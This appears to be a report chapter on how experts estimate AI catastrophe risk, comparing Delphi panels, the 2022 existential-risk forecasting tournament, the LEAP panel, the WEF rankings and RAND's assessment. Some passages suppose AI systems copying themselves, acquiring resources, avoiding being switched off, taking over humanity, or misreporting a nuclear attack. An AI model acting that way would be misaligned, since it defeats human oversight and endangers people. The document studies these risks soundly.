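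The thresholds are also low by the standards of research on global catastrophes. One proposal ÓhÉigeartaigh cites sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The Delphi study's threshold is a tenth of that for deaths and a hundredth for damage. Forecasters asked about the death of 10% of humanity, a much higher threshold, have given far lower probabilities.

The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks were already costing more than $10 billion every year. The change left a loss of $50 billion without a level. Even $100 billion may not require an extraordinary event if losses add up over five years, since millions of ordinary frauds could then count as a catastrophe. One expert on false information seems to have divided the threshold into $20 billion a year, and argued that scams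 worldwide already cost far more than that and that scammers were widely adopting AI.

It is also unclear how much of a loss to blame on AI. One expert asked whether to count all the harm involved or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, making them less likely to get a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, they might be no better off without the formula, and the two ways of counting would give very different totals. Similarly, an expert who blamed AI for all scams that used it would give a much higher rating than one who subtracted the scams that would have happened anyway.

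The types of harm aren't equivalent, either. The researchers admit that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. This matters for control risks because, at the top level, the permanent loss of self-government counts as no worse than a large financial loss.

According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, would treat risks of this size as intolerable. A 10% chance of a million deaths in five years would certainly be intolerable, but it's less clear that the comparison works for a category that also includes financial losses spread over a whole economy. Someone setting a safety limit for AI would need separate probabilities for each type of harm.

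### Why the 24 figures can't be added

Adding the chances for the five risks with the highest average severity gives 90%. Adding the chances for all 18 risks at 10% or more gives at least 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. As with control risk and destruction risk, the sum counts some disasters more than once. Suppose two companies race to release a model, regulators fail to check it, and a criminal uses it to make a deadly virus. This event fits competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

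If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance, we could multiply the chances of avoiding each one to find that the chance of at least one catastrophe was 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But these risks aren't independent, because a single careless release could cause several catastrophes, and better regulation could make many of them less likely at once.

At the other extreme, if every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The published averages are therefore compatible with any overall probability from 21.5% to near certainty. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another. To get an overall probability, the team would have had to ask the experts directly how likely AI was to cause at least one catastrophe by 2030.

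### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. The responsibility rating combined whether they ought to act, whether they have the skills and resources to do so, and how much they contribute to the harm.

The panel's median vulnerability ratings for AI users and people affected by AI decisions were 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. For responsibility, people affected by AI decisions scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, scored 4 or 5. The panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

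MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers won't be enough. A company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. The researchers suggest changing these incentives through regulation, liability or compulsory insurance. This argument applies whether a catastrophe means deaths or financial losses. But the panel assigned the most responsibility for acting to AI companies and government, and few of its members came from either group. Of the 227 members who named a type of employer, nine worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government.

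For these ratings, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and most falling exactly on it (over 60% according to the main text, over 50% according to the supplement). For vulnerability, 81% of the median ratings of 5 met this standard, but only 14% of the median ratings of 3 did. The researchers infer that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. But part of the difference follows from the definition, because the median on a five-point scale can be 5 only if at least half of the answers are 5, whereas it can be 3 when far fewer people choose 3.

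Some experts rejected the panel's emphasis on developers. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another blamed the organisations that put AI into their products, since they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it. Others wanted cloud providers to bear more responsibility, since they choose which models and safety tools to offer and what to charge for them. The researchers regard these disagreements as mostly moral. Better data could show who is exposed to a harm, but it couldn't settle whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for what its customers build.

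## Forecasting tournaments and repeated expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, unlike in the Delphi panel, the organisers score people's probabilities once they know the outcome and reward the most accurate. The largest tournament on threats to humanity took place in 2022 and included superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. On the questions with known outcomes by 2025, neither group had been more accurate overall.

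### Scoring a forecast

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Forecasters can expect their best Brier score, which is the lowest, when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes rain is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain of rain would raise that to 0.30, and reporting any other number would also raise it.

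The score barely distinguishes between forecasters on extinction questions. If people are still around in 2100, a 1% forecast will score 0.0001 and a 6% forecast 0.0036. That gap is smaller than the benefit of forecasting a 71% rather than a 70% chance of rain on a day when it rains. Survival would also be poor evidence of who was right, since one forecaster thought it 99% likely and the other 94%. Anyone who trusted them equally beforehand should afterwards favour the first by only 51 to 49. If humanity died out, the 6% forecast would score better (0.88 against 0.98), but no one would be alive to receive a prize for it.

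Forecasters can also report a different probability from the one they believe with almost no effect on their expected score. Someone who believes the risk is 6% but says 1%, perhaps to avoid looking like an alarmist, worsens that score by only 0.0025.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. Feedback on accuracy is slow, and it's hard to find short-range questions that can stand in for the long-range ones. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run the 2022 tournament, where the organisers tried two ways of addressing the problem.

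The organisers asked dozens of shorter-range questions, such as how well AI systems would do on certain tests, so that some results would arrive within a few years. For forecasts beyond 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded those who predicted these answers most closely.

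Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. She would score well because the actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, even though her own estimate was far from both. The organisers could pay her within months, but her reward would depend on how well she predicted the other participants' estimates, and those estimates could all be wrong.

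Some evidence suggests that people with good reciprocal scores also make accurate short-range forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, cautions that nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The question matters because the best reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, compared with 3% among AI experts overall. Superforecasters also outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This may be because they are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

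### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team so that each side could try to persuade the other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

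Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, and the organisers offered prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

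| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts differ from row to row. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions and 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear questions, while the last row covers experts of every kind.

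Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. As in the 2008 Oxford poll, participants thought an AI catastrophe was unusually likely to kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, compared with 25% and 7% for the experts.

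Experts and superforecasters differed most, in relative terms, over engineered pathogens. The experts' probability that these would kill a tenth of humanity was about four times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was a hundred times as high. But only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The organisers had also kept these questions out of the team discussions because they worried that participants might spread dangerous ideas, so neither group could challenge the other's reasons.

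Experts were gloomier about only some threats. Karger says the two groups gave nearly identical extinction forecasts, about 0.004%, for asteroids and other causes outside human control. They also roughly agreed on the chance that a natural disease would kill a tenth of humanity. In both cases, forecasters can start from a long physical or historical record.

Forecasters had much less evidence about nuclear risk. Some used a base rate of zero, since no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate events. Cold War near misses made some participants more worried, but nobody could say how close each one had come to war. Participants also disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a severe nuclear winter. The institute thinks this disagreement may explain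 why the groups' forecasts were closer on nuclear catastrophe than on nuclear extinction.

Every question in the table is about deaths, so the answers measure destruction risk, not control risk.

People also struggle to express very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, answers about extinction were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement worried that the experts' 3% for AI might partly reflect the same effect. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who were used to thinking in probabilities. The reader pointed out that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. That seems right, and the organisers can't rule it out because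 they didn't test the effect on the tournament's participants.

### Why the debate changed few minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the working paper on the tournament, reports large disagreements and minimal convergence. In a later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that this lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed all the new evidence, but makes more sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

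They support this with two findings about the people most worried about AI, who gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and who overestimated how pessimistic other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable has no reason to expect anything strange in the next two years. The second is harder to explain as careful reasoning. But both findings concern only the worried side, and the superforecasters didn't change their minds either.

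The two sides did not settle their disagreement in their written arguments. In Hadshar's summary, doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look risky. Others replied that people would hand over control because doing so would be so efficient, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

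Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed when they assumed that very powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI existed by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap in percentage points grew, but the ratio between the estimates fell from about nine to six.

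Participants blamed the format as well. One disliked debating such complex subjects in comment threads and wanted live calls. Another waited more than a week for most replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. He also never got to know his dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. Many experts weren't there to defend their views because about 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

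Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had asked participants to persuade each other on too many questions (59). Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as recalling that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

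Better conversations probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though they might have helped. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that participants disagreed about how fragile the world is in general. A few months of arguing about AI would be unlikely to change that. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organisers asked some participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't.

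### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (a tally that seems to count each date as a separate question). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

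Despite that overall tie, the results differed greatly between subjects. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Across four measures, they gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. For example, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%.

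Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did on all these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

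Neither kind of forecaster beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The participants' combined median was about one standard deviation better than the typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat trend extension. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits both methods.

The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

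This weak correlation undercuts the argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust because of their record, but it doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. The accuracy scores come from only 38 questions, many of them easy, so they partly reflect luck and would correlate weakly with almost anything. The AI results don't vindicate the experts' 3% estimate either. They show that experts were less wrong about how capable AI would become, but much of the disagreement was about whether capable AI would kill people.

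The next batch of outcomes is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by about nine to one, whereas humanity's survival would not strongly favour the experts.

### Bringing the two camps together

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI to work out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between these figures doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

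Karger says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet their estimates barely converged. He therefore rejects poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement. A lack of expertise or time could still have contributed, but there is no sign that another few hundred hours would have produced agreement.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They hoped to find one that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups' views closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer to the best question would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

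One crux was whether an independent evaluator would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would worry both groups. But the sceptics thought it about 1% likely by 2030, and it would raise their estimate of the risk only from about 0.1% to 1%, still far below 20%. Another crux for the concerned group was a war between major powers, perhaps because governments at war might rush to develop AI.

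Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas, though they may have imagined different systems when they read this definition.

The sceptics and the concerned were also much closer about the next thousand years, giving 30% and 40% chances respectively that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, far more than their forecast of 0.12%. Part of the gap is because the longer question covers more outcomes, but the sceptics also seem to expect most of the danger after 2100. Karger concludes that the groups disagree largely about long-run expectations and about how the world works, such as whether governments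 generally respond well to new dangers.

These questions mostly leave out scenarios in which humanity loses control peacefully. The 2100 question defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". One way to qualify as a collapse was for world output to fall below $1 trillion a year, roughly a hundredth of today's. An AI takeover that left people alive would count only if it also did damage on that scale. Permanent AI rule over eight billion well-fed people in a thriving economy would therefore not count as a catastrophe.

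A takeover that left people poor could also be hard to classify. If AI systems ran a huge economy but gave people almost nothing, world output might stay high while living standards collapsed. The thousand-year question covers this case better because it counts very low well-being. But it would not count a takeover that left people powerless but content, so neither question fully measures the risk of losing control.

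### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it regularly surveys the same group of more than 300 AI experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and members of the public. Repeating a question to the same people makes it easier to distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who answered, which was difficult when comparing the large surveys of AI researchers.

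In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. It asked for two conditional forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these expert medians:

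| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than 12 times the slow one. Forecasters on both sides reasoned that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

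The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

Even under rapid progress, LEAP's 10% for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, where the question had no such condition. The change in respondents could easily account for the difference, since the tournament's organisers recruited partly from organisations that work on existential risk and LEAP draws on a broader group. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

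The wave also included a question closer to control risk. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on a widely used democracy index. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040. Respondents who expected this thought AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. The 25% isn't an estimate of permanent disempowerment, because authoritarian governments can fall.

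### How much of the danger comes from AI

Under rapid progress, the experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by that person's figure for all causes, then took the median. By this measure, AI accounted for 67% of the total risk under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

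Dividing the two published medians, 10% by 15%, also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose three experts put AI risk at 1%, 10% and 12%, and total risk at 2%, 40% and 15%, respectively. Dividing the medians, 10% and 15%, gives 67%, but the individual shares are 50%, 25% and 80%, with a median of 50%. The institute's method describes a typical expert better because it never divides one person's answer by another's.

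For an expert who gave exactly 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, the remaining 5% is the chance of a catastrophe in a future where AI doesn't cause one. The total risk from other causes could be higher, because AI and, say, an asteroid could both cause catastrophes before 2100. If the AI and non-AI risks were independent, this expert's total for non-AI causes would be about 5.6%. The more the risks overlap, the less we can infer about the other dangers from AI's "share" of the total.

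Respondents disagreed about whether it made sense to divide the risk between AI and other causes. Those who attributed a large share to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others rejected this and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, the first group might attribute the deaths to AI and the second to the virus, even if both expected the same number.

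The wording may not have settled this, because the institute's summary describes the event in one place as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere as "AI-related", which is much broader. On the broader reading, AI's share could approach 100% just because people used AI for everything, including running the armies and laboratories that could cause a catastrophe even without it.

### When a predicted vote became a probability

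To calculate an overall risk from the conditional forecasts, we also need to know how likely each scenario is. LEAP's earlier results seemed to supply these probabilities. In 2025, the institute announced that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which would leave 49% for a moderate scenario.

The institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Like reciprocal scoring, this gives a vague question an answer that organisers can check, in this case by counting votes. The forecasts don't give the probability that a scenario will come true.

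In an election, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" might be almost certain that most of them will choose something else, and so give rapid progress a probability close to zero. Another expert might also answer 23% because she expects either a small minority or a large majority to choose "rapid", depending on what happens.

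Readers first pointed out that the scenarios were only the best available matches, so reality might not fit any of them closely. They then noticed that the figures weren't probabilities. The institute accepted both points and rewrote its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The correction also means that readers can't use the 23% as a weight to combine the 2026 forecasts into an overall risk. They can't multiply the 10% risk under rapid progress by 23%, do the same for the other scenarios, and add the results. An overall figure would require asking the panel directly, either for the probability of each scenario or for the risk without any conditions.

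## Foresight exercises and government risk assessments

Experts in a survey or tournament assess threats that the organisers have already chosen, but foresight exercises and government risk assessments include the step of choosing the threats. Participants then often rate those threats on coarse scales, such as low, medium and high, instead of giving probabilities. AI now regularly appears on these lists, but its position depends heavily on the time frame and the method. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th of 33 risks over two years and fifth over ten. In a 2024 assessment for the US government, the research organisation RAND estimated how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but gave no probability for an AI catastrophe.

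### How horizon scanning works

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of threats and opportunities that few people have noticed. Conservation scientists have run a scan every year since 2009 to find new issues that could affect wildlife, and risk researchers have since used the method to look for emerging dangers from biotechnology. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland describe the conservation version in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). About 25 experts take part, in five steps:

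1. **Gathering.** Over several months, the experts search papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each then anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important.
2. **Scoring.** A facilitator sends everyone the summaries, and the experts anonymously score how well each issue meets those criteria. The top scorers form a shortlist about twice as long as the final list.
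3. **Checking.** Each expert investigates about five shortlisted issues that other people submitted, looking for evidence for and against them. The issues usually go to non-specialists, who may have fewer preconceptions.
4. **Discussion.** The group meets and goes through the whole shortlist, still without knowing who proposed what. Members ask, for example, whether an issue is really new or just an old one repackaged.
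5. **Rescoring.** Everyone scores the issues again in private, and the group publishes the top 15.

The anonymous, repeated scoring comes from the Delphi method, but it measures how well an issue suits the list, not how probable it is. If 25 people submit two to five issues each, the final 15 are 12% to 30% of the 50 to 125 candidates. Antarctic researchers who used a similar process to set scientific priorities were more selective, cutting about 1,000 questions to 80.

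Horizon scans look for new issues, so they should leave out nuclear war, however dangerous it is, and a threat's absence from a scan is no evidence that it is small. Wintle and colleagues report that expert participants still drift towards important but well-known issues, and suggest asking everyone whether they have heard of each one. They also recommend judging importance separately, in a follow-up exercise with governments or other organisations, because that judgment depends on people's values.

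About a decade after the 2009 conservation scan, a review found that five of its 15 topics had clearly become more prominent, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had made little difference. In 2010, 77% of the conservation organisations surveyed had never heard of microplastics, so the experts had spotted some things early. But the reviewers relied partly on another round of expert scoring, and they examined only the topics that the 2009 group had picked, so their review can't show how many important developments the group missed.

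Scanning can also lead directly to action. An online system that the Australian government uses picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm, which had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Australia then began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Such clear cases are unusual, because policymakers draw on many sources and often don't say which one persuaded them.

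### Twelve risks with "infinite" impact

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) tried to list every threat with an impact that is infinite for practical purposes. Such a threat would end all human life, or cause civilisation to collapse into great suffering and never recover. They believed that nobody had made such a list before.

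They began by searching the academic literature for threats that might have an infinite impact, and kept those that people could do something about. They then compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations and held two workshops in January 2014, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with people from the financial sector in London. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse. The final list has four groups:

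- **Current risks:** extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, a global pandemic and global system collapse.
- **Risks from outside human activity:** a major asteroid impact and a supervolcano.
- **Emerging risks:** synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences.
- **Global policy risk:** future bad global governance.

Pamlin and Armstrong's list of twelve risks put AI and nanotechnology beside nuclear war, years before ChatGPT. But they didn't choose the risks solely by how dangerous they were. They left out nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could prevent one or limit the damage, and population growth because it does its harm through other risks on the list, such as climate change.

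The usual formula, in which risk equals probability times impact, also can't rank threats whose impact is treated as infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity gives infinity, so a threat with a one-in-a-billion chance would count as much as one with a one-in-ten chance.

Pamlin and Armstrong agreed that such risks need new tools. They still published rough probabilities, which they called placeholders and hoped to refine through expert elicitation and simulations. In another chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Beard, Rowe and Fox criticise these figures for lacking a transparent method and suggest a Delphi study for any update. The criticism seems fair, because a reader who disagrees with even a provisional probability needs to know how its authors reached it.

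The list only partly covers control risk. Bad global governance is the closest item, but Pamlin and Armstrong used the term for destructive policies that a future global government might adopt in response to the other threats. Their worst AI scenario is a highly intelligent system that builds a world without humans, and they thought such a system more likely to cause extinction than any lesser harm. Peaceful disempowerment wouldn't count as an infinite impact under their definition, because humanity survives and civilisation doesn't collapse into suffering.

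### The World Economic Forum's ranking for 2026

The World Economic Forum's report is based on a survey, although Wintle and colleagues list the 2019 edition among their examples of horizon scanning. For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum collected the views of more than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, academia, international organisations and civil society. They considered 33 risks over three time frames. These are the ranks of six of them:

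| Risk | 2026 | Two years (to 2028) | Ten years (to 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| State-based armed conflict | 2 | 5 | Outside top 10 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | Outside top 10 | 26 | 2 |

AI ranks 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list, the largest rise of any risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low on the two-year list because respondents see its harm as fairly distant, or as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

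The time horizon alone can't explain AI's ranks in the table, because AI ranks eighth for 2026 but 30th for 2028. The ranks probably differ because the questions did. For 2026, respondents picked a single top risk, and 4% chose AI. The other two columns rank the risks by severity score. If 4% of people think AI is the greatest danger and almost everyone else thinks it is minor, AI will rank high in a count of first choices and low in an average. The fall from eighth to 30th therefore doesn't show that respondents expect AI to become safer by 2028.

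These rankings are also weak evidence about threats to humanity's survival. The ten-year top ten includes inequality and pollution but not biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards, although respondents under 30 ranked those tenth. A respondent could reasonably rank extreme weather as the decade's most severe risk while believing that nuclear weapons, but not extreme weather, could kill a tenth of humanity.

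Respondents also chose one of five words, from "calm" to "stormy", to describe the general outlook. Half picked "turbulent" or "stormy" for the next two years, and 57% did so for the next ten. "Stormy" meant that global catastrophes were looming, but the survey didn't attach a probability to it, so the answers can't be compared with those from a forecasting tournament.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

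In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the risks over the next 30 years. At their request, a research centre that RAND runs for the department produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the Act a blueprint for this kind of work but argues that no government yet systematically tries to understand such risks.

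The Act defines existential risk as covering only outcomes "that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Bostrom and Ord would count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but it falls outside the Act's definition. It might still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines more loosely as something that could significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale.

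RAND also took its list of six hazards from the Act. The team did not poll experts. It searched research databases and summarised what published studies had found about each hazard, including how likely it was:

| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once every 10 million years or so |
| Supervolcano | Once every 15,000 years or so |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
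| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C |
| Severe pandemic | No figure, but strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase |
| AI | No figure, because the likelihood is "deeply uncertain" |

The team expected the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall over the next decade, and the other four risks to rise. It couldn't determine how much the risk from AI would rise.

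Willis and colleagues say they didn't build the assessment around probabilities because the evidence for many of the hazards is too thin, and because comparing such different processes by their probabilities would hide more than it revealed. They instead described how each catastrophe could unfold and where people could intervene. They set out separate scales for deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society and the loss of human capabilities. The scale for deaths has four levels, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".

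The team also doubted that structured expert elicitation would help with very new risks, because they would have little confidence in the resulting numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox, by contrast, name AI as a prime candidate for structured elicitation because so many existing estimates come from unstructured surveys.

No procedure can supply evidence that doesn't exist, and a careful panel can still be wrong. But a panel records why its members disagree, which is useful even if nobody trusts the final percentage. If an assessment leaves out the percentage, an official who has to divide a budget between pandemics and AI will still act on some view of how likely each threat is, and may never write that view down.

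### How RAND handled AI

RAND used "deeply uncertain" to mean that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the forces that shape the future interact, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. The team therefore traced ways AI could do harm. It compared AI to fuel on a fire, since AI has no physical force of its own but can make other dangers worse. For example, an AI system that advises military leaders might wrongly report an incoming nuclear attack, and a leader might retaliate. AI could also help someone design a pathogen, though making it would still be difficult. Attackers might corrupt the data that a power grid's protection system relies on, so that it misses an intrusion.

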